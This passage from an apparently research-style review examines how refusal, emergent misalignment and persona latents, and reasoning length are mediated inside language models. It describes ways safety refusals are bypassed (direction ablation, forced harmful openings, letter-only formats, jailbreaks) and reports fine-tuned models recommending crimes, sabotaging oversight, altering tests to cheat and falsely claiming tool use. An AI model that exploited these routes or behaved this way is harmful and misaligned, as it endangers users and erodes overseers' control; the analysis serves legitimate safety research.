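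Later studies use the same distinction to explain why some harmful requests succeed. *HARC* (2026) measured both signals during several kinds of attack and found that some attacks lower only the refusal signal, while others lower both. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared requests in 18 languages. In many cases where a model complied, a simple classifier could still detect harm in the activations, but the value along the refusal direction was low. They conclude that the refusal mechanism was intact but not triggered.

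A low value may cause the compliance or only accompany it. To test this, researchers could raise the value to its level in the English version of the same request and see whether the refusals return. They should raise it no further, because a large enough increase makes a model refuse almost anything.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, for example because a question lacks necessary information or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 such categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular.

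The test used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. Adding each direction to the model's activations raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. In Gemma, every direction brought refusal to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Some produced moral objections, while others produced short statements of confusion.

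Joad and colleagues conclude that steering works like a single control knob. Refusal rates near 100% are poor evidence for this, because any two directions that make a model refuse everything look alike. Their results at lower strengths are more informative. At those strengths, the directions from categories unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests failed altogether, leaving both rates at about 50%.

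In the invented network, different directions can have the same effect. Adding 6 to h₁ raises the sum as much as adding 6 to h₂, although the two directions are perpendicular. Joad and colleagues found evidence of a shared component in refusal using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into many parts, each rarely active. A small core of these parts was active across all kinds of refusal, and others were specific to one or a few.

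Removing the directions gave very different results. The percentages below are the shares of harmful prompts that a model no longer refused after the direction was removed.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

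Most of the 11 directions were therefore sufficient for refusal in the sense of Arditi and colleagues, but few came close to being necessary. The direction computed from a mixture of prompts did better, presumably because averaging over categories strengthens what they share. Joad and colleagues report that removing the general safety direction nearly eliminated refusals in the safety categories. This result is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma, unless the prompts in this test were mostly of other kinds. Joad and colleagues state that they did not try to establish causal mediation, and none of their interventions replaces the value for a harmful prompt with the value from a harmless one.

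### The opening words of an answer

A second group of claims places the mediator in the answer itself. On this view, safety depends largely on how an answer begins, because a model that has written "I cannot" will tend to continue with a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared safety-trained models with their base models. On the same harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed most for the first few tokens and much less for later ones.

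They also forced base models, which have no safety training, to begin their answers with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers on 330 harmful instructions changed as follows:

| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Conversely, when safety-trained models had to continue an answer that began harmfully, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half, which shows that an answer's opening affects the rest of it.

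Mediation analysis can take safety training as the treatment and estimate how much of its effect passes through the opening of the answer. In a crossover design, the trained model would write the first few words and the base model would continue. The experiment by Qi and colleagues comes close to this for Llama 2, because it starts the base model's answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the trained version begins with one of these for 96.1% of harmful instructions. Training lowers the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 0%, and these two-word openings alone lower it by 52 to 54 points. The indirect effect through the first two words is therefore about three quarters of the total.

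This proportion depends on the length of the opening. It rises to 97% with the five-word opening "I apologize, but I cannot", and would be 100% by definition if the opening included the entire answer, because the base model would have nothing left to write. Researchers therefore have to state the length of the opening, and readers can learn little from a high proportion when the opening is long.

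### When the mediator is part of the outcome

The opening words are also part of the text that a judge evaluates, so mediator and outcome can overlap. One measure that Arditi and colleagues used counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" anywhere. If the mediator is an opening of "I cannot", this measure guarantees an effect of 100 points, even if a complete harmful answer follows. Arditi and colleagues found such answers, and also harmless answers that contained no refusal phrase. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, for example, one modified model explained that it is round. They therefore also had a separate model rate whether each answer was safe.

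A judge model can make a similar error. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are harmful, and a researcher pastes "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in front of each without changing the rest. If the judge now labels only 20 as harmful, the opening seems to have prevented 40 harmful answers, even though all 60 still contain the harmful text.

The opening words of an answer can affect both the judge's rating and what the model writes next, and two tests can separate these effects. Pasting an opening onto finished answers measures its effect on the judge. Forcing the model to start with that opening and then write the rest measures its effect on the model, provided the judge sees only the words after the opening. A related problem is that Arditi and colleagues selected their direction for its effect on the first word of the answer. Their ratings of complete answers are better evidence that the direction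 controls more than the opening.

### Rewriting a text twice

Pasting works for a fixed phrase but not for a quality that runs through the whole answer, such as an apologetic tone. Researchers can ask a language model to rewrite the answer without that tone, but the model often changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a correction for this in *RATE*. They developed it for reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human preferences, but it could apply to any automatic judge.

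Their method rewrites each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. It compares the two rewritten versions with each other and ignores the original. If R is the score, y a text with the attribute, y₀ its rewrite without the attribute and y₀₁ the rewrite of y₀ with the attribute restored, the estimated effect is

R(y₀₁) − R(y₀)

averaged over texts. For texts that lack the attribute at first, the order is reversed. Both versions have passed through the rewriter, so its habitual changes should cancel out.

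Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using an attribute that should not affect the score, whether the first letter is a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would make the initial vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the mistakes and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole data set, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many mistakes they added, while the error in the estimate from one rewrite grew. When they applied the method to real reward models, the apparent preference for long answers was much smaller than in a simple comparison of long and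 short ones.

Double rewriting assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes are the same whether it adds or removes the attribute, and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption is doubtful for refusals. A rewriter that makes an answer less apologetic may also add useful details, then delete them when it restores the apology. The two versions then differ in those details as well as in tone, and the effect of the details is counted as an effect of tone. Readers would have to compare the rewritten pairs to rule this out. Even when the method works, it measures how a judge responds to a tone, not how the tone affects what a model writes next.

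### Training on different wordings

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe answers, varying only the wording of the safe answers. They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon. For Llama 3.1 8B, the compliance rates on two test sets of each kind were as follows.

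| Form of the safe answers in training | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then explanation | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Explanation, then refusal sentence | 2% and 4% | 60% and 54% |
| Explanation only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 2% and 4% | 44% and 46% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then explanation | 2% and 2% | 55% and 55% |

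A refusal sentence is thus not necessary for safe behaviour, although the experiments with forced openings show that it can be sufficient. The thank-you phrase reduced compliance with harmless requests almost as much as the refusal sentence did, so most of that reduction seems to come from training on a fixed opening, regardless of its wording.

These are total effects of the training data. Kim and Kim also propose a mediator. They suggest that fixed openings teach a model to react to superficial cues such as the word "kill". To test this, they included the refusal sentence only in training answers to requests with one keyword. Compliance with harmless requests containing that keyword fell, for example from 88% to 72% for "shoot". For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when they attached the sentence to any of the other keywords, so only 6 of the 24 percentage points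 are specific to "money". The experiment supports a link between keywords and refusal, but it does not measure how much of the overall effect of fixed openings depends on such links.

### Forced multiple choice

The format of an answer can also prevent a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They put each question to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with its answer options and again without them. The models almost never refused questions with the options, even those they usually refused without them.

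They designed a good test of the treatment by varying parts of the prompt separately, and traced this effect to the instruction to reply with a single letter. For questions that Llama usually refused, this instruction lowered the probability that the answer began with "I", which they treated as a sign of refusal, from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that it faced a multiple-choice question had much less effect.

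Epifantsev and colleagues also measured how closely activations aligned with the refusal direction. In layer 11 of Llama, the cosine similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused, about 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, and about 0.03 for harmless prompts. So the format changes the mediator, M, and earlier work shows that M can affect refusal.

The causal test, however, concerned a different mediator, the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. Removing them lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of "I" from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers had little effect. The ten heads are in layers 24 to 31, so removing them cannot have changed the refusal direction in layer 11 before the model produced its first token.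 The test therefore provides no evidence that the direction mediates the effect of the format. In Qwen, removing the corresponding heads did not bring refusals back at all.

The mediator and outcome overlap here too. The letters and "I" are alternatives for the same position, where the probabilities of all possible words add up to 1, so when the letters become less likely, other words must become more likely. In open answers, "I" was a good sign of refusal, since it began 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other answers. But a model that has lost part of its ability to choose a letter might also begin with "I think the answer is B". Letting it finish the answer would show whether it was refusing.

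To test the direction, researchers could run the multiple-choice prompt but set the value along the direction to the one the same question produces in its open form. If the model then refused about as often as it does in the open form, most of the format's effect on refusal would pass through the direction. If it still chose a letter, the lower value in layer 11 would be a by-product of the format rather than the reason the model answers.

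## Personas and emergent misalignment

In most of the cases so far, the treatment was a change in the prompt. It can also be a change in training, in which case the mediator is something that training alters inside the model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course.

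In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice activates the malicious characters because they make bad advice more probable, and this also brings out those characters' other behaviours.

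In this claim, X is whether the training examples give bad or good advice, M is the activation of internal features that represent such characters, and Y is the share of harmful answers to 44 questions unrelated to the training.

### Finding the persona latents

To find these features, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the model's activations h at each token as a sum:

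h ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction and each z is a number that says how active this direction is. A direction and its activation together make up a latent. The autoencoder had 2.1 million latents, of which only 64 could be active at any token. Researchers guess what a latent represents by reading the texts on which it is most active, though latents need not match the units that the model itself uses. The search had four steps:

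1. Run the original model and nine misaligned ones on the 44 questions, and rank the latents by how much their average activation rose.
2. Take 1,000 latents with large increases. Steer the original model with each one, by adding its direction to the activations at every token, at 0.4 times their typical size.
3. Take the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment and try 15 strengths for each, from 0.05 to 0.75. Choose the highest strength at which at most 10% of answers are incoherent.
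4. Keep the ten latents that cause the most misalignment at their chosen strength.

The strongest of the ten latents was latent 10, so numbered because its activation rose the tenth most. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to disable a model's safety training by asking it to play an unrestrained character. Wang and colleagues called it the toxic persona latent. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

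### Evidence for each step

The evidence that training changes the latent is strong. The researchers chose the training data themselves and compared bad advice with good advice on the same subjects. The rise in latent 10 separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in this comparison. Steering the original model towards latent 10 also made it better at predicting the text of every bad-advice data set, and worse at predicting almost all the good-advice ones. Fine-tuning rewards better prediction, which is probably why training on bad advice raises the latent.

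The evidence that the latent can change behaviour is also strong. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting it made misaligned models give fewer.

Neither result shows how much of training's effect passes through the latent. Suppose a model has two internal numbers, p and q, and gives harmful answers when p + q exceeds 5. Training on bad advice raises p slightly and q a lot.

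| Run | p | q | p + q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 2 | Harmless |
| Misaligned model | 2 | 6 | 8 | Harmful |
| Original model, 4 added to p | 5 | 1 | 6 | Harmful |
| Misaligned model, 4 subtracted from p | −2 | 6 | 4 | Harmless |
| Misaligned model, p held at its original value | 1 | 6 | 7 | Harmful |
| Original model, p set to its misaligned value | 2 | 1 | 3 | Harmless |

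Here p passes every test that Wang and colleagues applied to latent 10. It rises with training, steering it upwards causes harm, and steering it downwards prevents harm. But its natural indirect effect is zero with either reference value (last two rows), and the whole effect of training passes through q.

### Selecting mediators by their effect on the outcome

The search procedure makes this mistake easier to make. It first selects latents whose activation increases with training, then keeps only those that cause harmful answers when steered. Every latent that remains will therefore show both links, whether or not it mediates the effect of training. A language model has many directions that can produce malicious text, and a search through 1,000 candidates is likely to find some of them.

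Selection can also exaggerate the size of an effect. Suppose none of 1,000 latents has any effect, but random variation in the answers gives each measurement a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The latent with the largest measured effect will still appear to raise misalignment by about 6.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the ten latents of Wang and colleagues, which worked in several misaligned models, but measuring their effects on questions not used in the search would remove this bias. The search could also miss important mediators because it steers one latent at a time. The neurons in GPT-2 had a far larger combined effect on gender bias than their separate effects suggested.

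In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. From the latents that rose or fell most in training, they chose 126 whose descriptions suggested a link to harm or safety. Steering with 25 of these caused misalignment, whereas steering with latents picked at random from the same lists almost never did. The descriptions therefore helped identify latents that could cause misalignment, but the size of a latent's change in training did not predict how strongly it could steer the model. A latent mediates much of the effect only if it changes enough in training and has enough influence on the model over the range of that change, so ranking latents by change alone or by steering strength alone does not identify the main mediators.

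Steering a latent that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant raised misalignment in Gemma 3 27B to 62%. Fine-tuning had produced at most 35% in that model. The latent clearly has a strong effect on misalignment. But steering it had a larger effect than fine-tuning did in total, so the steering result cannot measure how much of the fine-tuning effect passes through the latent, unless other pathways work in the opposite direction. More likely, steering pushed the latent further than fine-tuning did.

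Steering could also reduce misalignment to about 1% in misaligned models, but this is weak evidence about the cause. In Gemma 2, adding a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%. The added politeness may override whatever makes the model harmful. The latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also failed to suppress it reliably in the fine-tuned versions of the same models.

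### When the latent and the behaviour come apart

Some of Wang and colleagues' own results complicate the claim. When they mixed good and bad examples, latent 10 rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. These results are compatible with mediation if the latent has to pass a threshold before it affects answers. Researchers could test the threshold explanation by giving the original model the latent values from models trained on different amounts of bad data. Values from the 5% model should cause no misalignment, while values from a model with more bad data should.

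In a second dissociation, training a misaligned model on correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5% within 35 steps, but the latent did not return to its original level.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that cheat, for instance by altering the tests that check the code. The resulting model scored 0% on the 44 questions, yet latent 10 was more active than in a model that had learned not to cheat. Wang and colleagues see this higher activation as a possible early warning, because the cheating model behaved worse in other ways, such as more often claiming results from tools it could not use. But steering the original model with latent 10 did not increase such false claims, although it increased sabotage of oversight and invented facts. This suggests that the latent did not cause the false claims, even though training raised both. Steering with a different latent, which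 responds to characters who lie, did increase them.

Different kinds of harm also seem to have different causes in the models trained on bad advice. Steering GPT-4o with latent 10 led it to recommend illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm latent did produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues compared the mixture of harmful behaviours in each trained model with the mixture each latent produced, and no model's mixture matched that of any one latent. A combined misalignment score does not show these differences, so researchers should estimate an indirect effect for each kind of harm.

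### The missing test

The two hybrid outcomes that would settle the question are Y(1, M(0)), the answers of the misaligned model with the latent at its original value, and Y(0, M(1)), the answers of the original model with the latent at its misaligned value. For the first, researchers would run both models on the same text and change the misaligned model's activations at each token:

h′ = h₁ + (z₀ − z₁)d

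Here h₁ is the misaligned model's activations, z₁ is the latent's activation in that model, z₀ is its activation in the original model, and d is the latent's direction. Swapping the two models' roles gives the second hybrid. Comparing each hybrid's answers with the same model's ordinary answers gives NIE(1) and NIE(0). Because the directions of different latents overlap, researchers should run the autoencoder on h′ to confirm that the latent now has the value z₀.

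Strong steering measures neither indirect effect, because it adds the same amount at every token regardless of the latent's value there. Wang and colleagues chose the steering strength based on how much incoherence it caused, not how much training had raised the latent. Subtracting a large multiple of the direction can push the activations well below the original model's value, as with p = −2 in the table, and can cancel harm that arises elsewhere.

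The test is harder to apply to long answers. The original model would have written different words, so its latent values at each position of its own answer are of little use. Researchers can instead run the original model on what the misaligned model has written so far. But latent 10 responds to malicious text, so once the answer has turned malicious, the latent's value will be high in the original model too, and holding it at that value will change little. A useful variant would hold the latent only while the misaligned model processes the question.

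### How close later experiments came

The nearest match replaces the output of attention heads instead of a latent. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on three kinds of harmful advice. In each version, they chose the five heads that pushed the activations most strongly along a direction separating misaligned answers from aligned ones. As the misaligned model wrote new answers, they replaced the output of these heads at every token with the output of the same heads in the original model, which was reading the same text.

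| Training data | Misaligned answers | With five chosen heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These are estimates of Y(1, M(0)), with the output of the five heads as the mediator. The indirect effects are 16, 38 and 31 percentage points. If the original model never gives misaligned answers to these prompts, these effects are between two fifths and three quarters of the total effect. Haseeb and Tahir did not select heads by their effect on behaviour, and they tested the heads on prompts they had not used to select them. However, there were only nine test prompts, and the heads may carry information other than a persona.

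They also tried the reverse replacement, moving the five heads into the original model, but measured only the effect on its activations. This closed roughly a fifth of the gap along the misalignment direction for medical advice and half for the other two. They did not test whether the original model would then write harmful answers, which NIE(0) requires.

Nadaf intervened on the persona representation itself in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and defined that representation without using any misaligned model. Nadaf ran the original model on the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflect how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences and fixed them before testing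 their effect on behaviour.

Removing these directions while a misaligned model wrote its answers eliminated 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 52%. Removing random directions did not reduce it. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45% of its answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning had, while adding random directions had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model could represent a harmful speaker before fine-tuning and that this representation can cause misaligned answers. But as in the refusal studies, removing the directions does not restore their original values, so the 36% is not the proportion mediated.

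Drake and Eberstadt (2026) obtained a similar result in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, removing the persona direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction left it at about 22%. Removing a persona direction taken from a model trained on insecure code also left it at about 22%, which suggests that different training data activate partly different representations.

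### Blocking a persona during training

Other experiments intervene during training. When Nadaf removed the persona directions throughout fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. An intervention that stops the training examples from having their intended effect removes the treatment along with the mediator, so the absence of broader harm is much less informative.

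Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, largely avoided this problem. They selected latents in Llama 3.1 8B by steering, then fine-tuned the model with an extra penalty whenever one of these latents moved past its value in the original model in the harmful direction. For latents that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

λ × average of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the latent's activation in the model being trained, z₀ its activation in the original model on the same text, and λ the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, broad misalignment fell by 93% on average across six subjects, while performance on the narrow task of giving bad advice fell by only about 4%. They measured misalignment on prompts that they had not used to select the latents.

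This nearly holds the latents at their original values, but it also changes the training process. The penalty may have changed more than the latents, so the 93% measures the total effect of adding the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found that misalignment can return if training continues for long enough, possibly through other latents or layers. Ordinary fine-tuning may not use these, because a model may rely on them only when the usual ones are blocked, much as later layers compensated for missing ones in the earlier ablation studies.

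Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer another way to intervene in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. Researchers start with a plain-language description of a trait and compute the difference between the model's mean activations with and without it. They choose the layer where the resulting vector steers the model most strongly, which is again a selection by outcome. They can then use the vector to monitor the trait, subtract it after training to suppress the trait, or add it during training to keep the model from acquiring the trait.

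Adding a harmful direction during training can prevent harm because the vector supplies the shift that would help the model predict the bad examples. Training therefore builds less of that shift into the model's parameters. When researchers stop adding the vector, the shift it supplied disappears.

Drake and Eberstadt tested the opposite intervention on a 7-billion-parameter model. When they steered the model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. Steering along random directions did not raise it. They infer that training compensated for the subtraction by strengthening the persona, and that the persona mediates the misalignment. The first inference fits the results with persona vectors and supports a link from the training data to this direction. The second needs one more measurement, because the compensation may also have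 changed other parts of the model. Holding the direction at its original value in the finished model would show how much of the additional misalignment passes through it.

### A competing account: personas that collapse

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. On this account, the model's representations of different characters become less distinct and less stable, so misalignment involves more than adopting a malicious character.

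In one study, models from four families played 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, the share of its answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Across the families, a measure of how consistently a character answered the same question fell by 75% on average. The models lost little or no accuracy on a general knowledge test, so a broad loss of ability does not explain the change.

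But training on secure code had much of the same effect. It raised the share of extreme answers in GPT-4o to 48% and lowered consistency by 60% on average, yet GPT-4o did not become misaligned. As with latent 10, the proposed mediator can change substantially without the outcome changing.

Costa and Vicente also looked for the collapse inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and computed the participation ratio:

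PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λᵢ are the variances of the activations along perpendicular directions. If two directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR is 2. If one has nine times the variance of the other, PR is 10²/(9² + 1²) ≈ 1.2, which means the characters differ mostly along one direction. Shifting all characters equally towards a malicious one would leave PR unchanged. After training on insecure code, PR in the final layer was 10.5% below its original value, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the two drops differed by only half a percentage point. This model may also be unsuitable for finding an effect specific to harmful data, because even training on secure code lowered the coherence of its ordinary answers from 99 to 46 on a 100-point scale.

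These results concern the link from training to the collapse of distinctions between characters. Costa and Vicente did not restore those distinctions in a misaligned model to see whether its harmful answers stopped, so the collapse could be a side effect. They do offer one argument against a simple change of character. Original models rate care and fairness low when they play a toxic character, whereas most models trained on insecure code rate both highly. But prompting a model to play a toxic character may not activate the same latents as fine-tuning does.

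The two accounts predict different results in three experiments, if each is taken as the main cause of misalignment:

| Experiment | If a malicious persona is active | If personas have collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the persona latents at their original values in the misaligned model | Harmful answers mostly stop | Harmful answers mostly continue |
| Set these latents to their misaligned values in the original model | Harmful answers appear, and role-play answers stay varied | Few harmful answers appear |
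| Train on harmful data while preserving the original role-play answers | The model still becomes broadly harmful | The model stays mostly harmless |

Costa and Vicente suggest the third experiment, including a check on characters and questions not used in training. Researchers would also need to confirm that the model still learns the narrow harmful task. Otherwise, a harmless result would be as hard to interpret as Nadaf's.

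Both processes may occur together, as Costa and Vicente expect, and one may cause the other. If holding the latents at their original values stops the harmful answers and makes the role-play answers varied and consistent again, the active persona is probably causing the collapse. If the harmful answers stop but the characters remain hard to tell apart, the collapse is a separate effect of training and contributes little to the harm.

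## Reasoning length and refusal of harmful requests

Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning, the mediator in the first section's invented example, makes real models more or less likely to refuse harmful requests. Some think it makes models safer by giving them room to recognise a harmful request and apply their rules. Others think it makes them less likely to refuse by giving them room to find reasons to help. Much of the disagreement arises because studies use different treatments.

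### Evidence for the two views

The best-known evidence that more reasoning helps comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which requested different amounts of reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini while attackers tried to make them break a rule. In one task, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage telling them to answer 42. The success rate of such attacks usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased. In another test, 40 people attacked o1-preview at five levels of requested reasoning without knowing which level they faced. A successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest.

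More reasoning did not help when an attacking program could freely rephrase requests for harmful information. The program often found wording so harmless that answering did not clearly violate any policy. Zaremba and colleagues therefore claim that more reasoning helps mainly with rules that leave little room for interpretation.

Much of the evidence for the opposite view comes from Qwen3, a family of open models whose users can switch reasoning on or off. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes on other prompts and with a different judge.

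| Study | Qwen3 model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| | 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| | 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| Latif and colleagues | 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| | 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| | 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| | 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Both comparisons keep the model's parameters and the prompts the same, so they measure the total effect of the switch. Comparisons between separately trained models are weaker evidence. Latif and colleagues also found that the reasoning version of OLMo 3 gave more unsafe answers than the ordinary chat version (7.6% against 3.9% on one benchmark), but they point out that the two versions differ in training data and objectives.

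Even for Qwen3, the direction of the effect is not settled. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that reasoning made the smallest model and the 235-billion-parameter model riskier but mid-sized models safer.

Results for DeepSeek-R1 are mixed too. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*, limited the model's output to 256, 512 or about 8,000 tokens. Safety scores rose with output length for some types of attack and fell for others, such as attacks written in cipher. But the limit applied to reasoning and answer together, so at 256 tokens many outputs may have ended before the model answered, leaving the judge to rate unfinished text.

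### Hard requests affect both length and compliance

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeChain* that unsafe responses from reasoning models tend to be longer than safe ones. But ambiguous requests may cause both the length and the harm, as in the first section's example. One borderline request in *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) was for a strategy to multiply profits on GameStop shares tenfold with borrowed money while ignoring the risks. Qwen3-4B refused with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it began to work out what the user wanted and how leveraged trading works.

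In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-1.7B on jailbreaks of three levels of complexity and measured how the share of reasoning tokens in sentences about safety varied with complexity.

| Complexity of the jailbreak | Average reasoning tokens | Harmful compliance | Safety share when the model refused | Safety share when it complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 371 | 9% | 55.1% | 27.2% |
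| Medium | 712 | 36% | 41.9% | 18.7% |
| High | 1,096 | 58% | 24.8% | 6.4% |

From the lowest level to the highest, reasoning grew by 725 tokens and compliance rose by 49 percentage points. The prompts also became more deceptive, so these two increases alone don't show that longer reasoning caused the higher compliance.

Wei and colleagues interpret the last two columns differently, arguing that complex attacks succeed because the model does too little safety reasoning. The difference in safety shares is large at every level, but the decision to refuse or comply can itself produce it. Suppose two reasoning texts each contain 100 tokens about safety. The refusing model adds 100 other tokens and stops, while the complying model adds 400 tokens to plan its answer. The safety shares are then 50% and 20%, even though the amount of safety reasoning is the same.

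The amount of safety reasoning in refusals probably rose while its share fell by more than half. If refusals were of average length, they contained about 200 safety tokens at the lowest level (55.1% of 371) and 270 at the highest (24.8% of 1,096).

Difficulty can even make length look harmful when more reasoning helps with every request. Consider an invented model with these average lengths and rates of harmful compliance:

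| | Clear requests | Ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 200 tokens, 10% | 600 tokens, 50% |
| High effort | 400 tokens, 5% | 1,200 tokens, 40% |

Raising the reasoning effort lowers compliance for both kinds of request. But at either effort setting, longer reasoning texts are followed by compliance far more often than shorter ones, because the longer texts come from the ambiguous requests.

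Zaremba and colleagues found that requesting more reasoning from OpenAI's models made attacks less successful on average. Yet at every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a median amount. The researchers suspect that the models got stuck in unproductive loops. It is also possible that the most effective attacks were the ones that caused long reasoning.

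### Different ways to change the length

Researchers can avoid confounding by setting the reasoning length themselves, but they can do this in many ways. Jiang and colleagues tried three on DeepSeek-R1 models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, gave open reasoning models fixed budgets.

| Study | Intended length | How the researchers imposed it | Harmful requests |
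|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | None | They insert an empty reasoning block | Safest |
| | Short | They start the reasoning with a sentence saying that the model can answer "without thinking much" | Safer than normal |
| | Long | They block the end of the reasoning, and may add "Wait", up to 10 times or until 10,000 tokens | Safer than normal |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 to 16,000 tokens | They cut the reasoning at the limit and add "Final Answer:", or add "Wait" if it ends too early | Little change |

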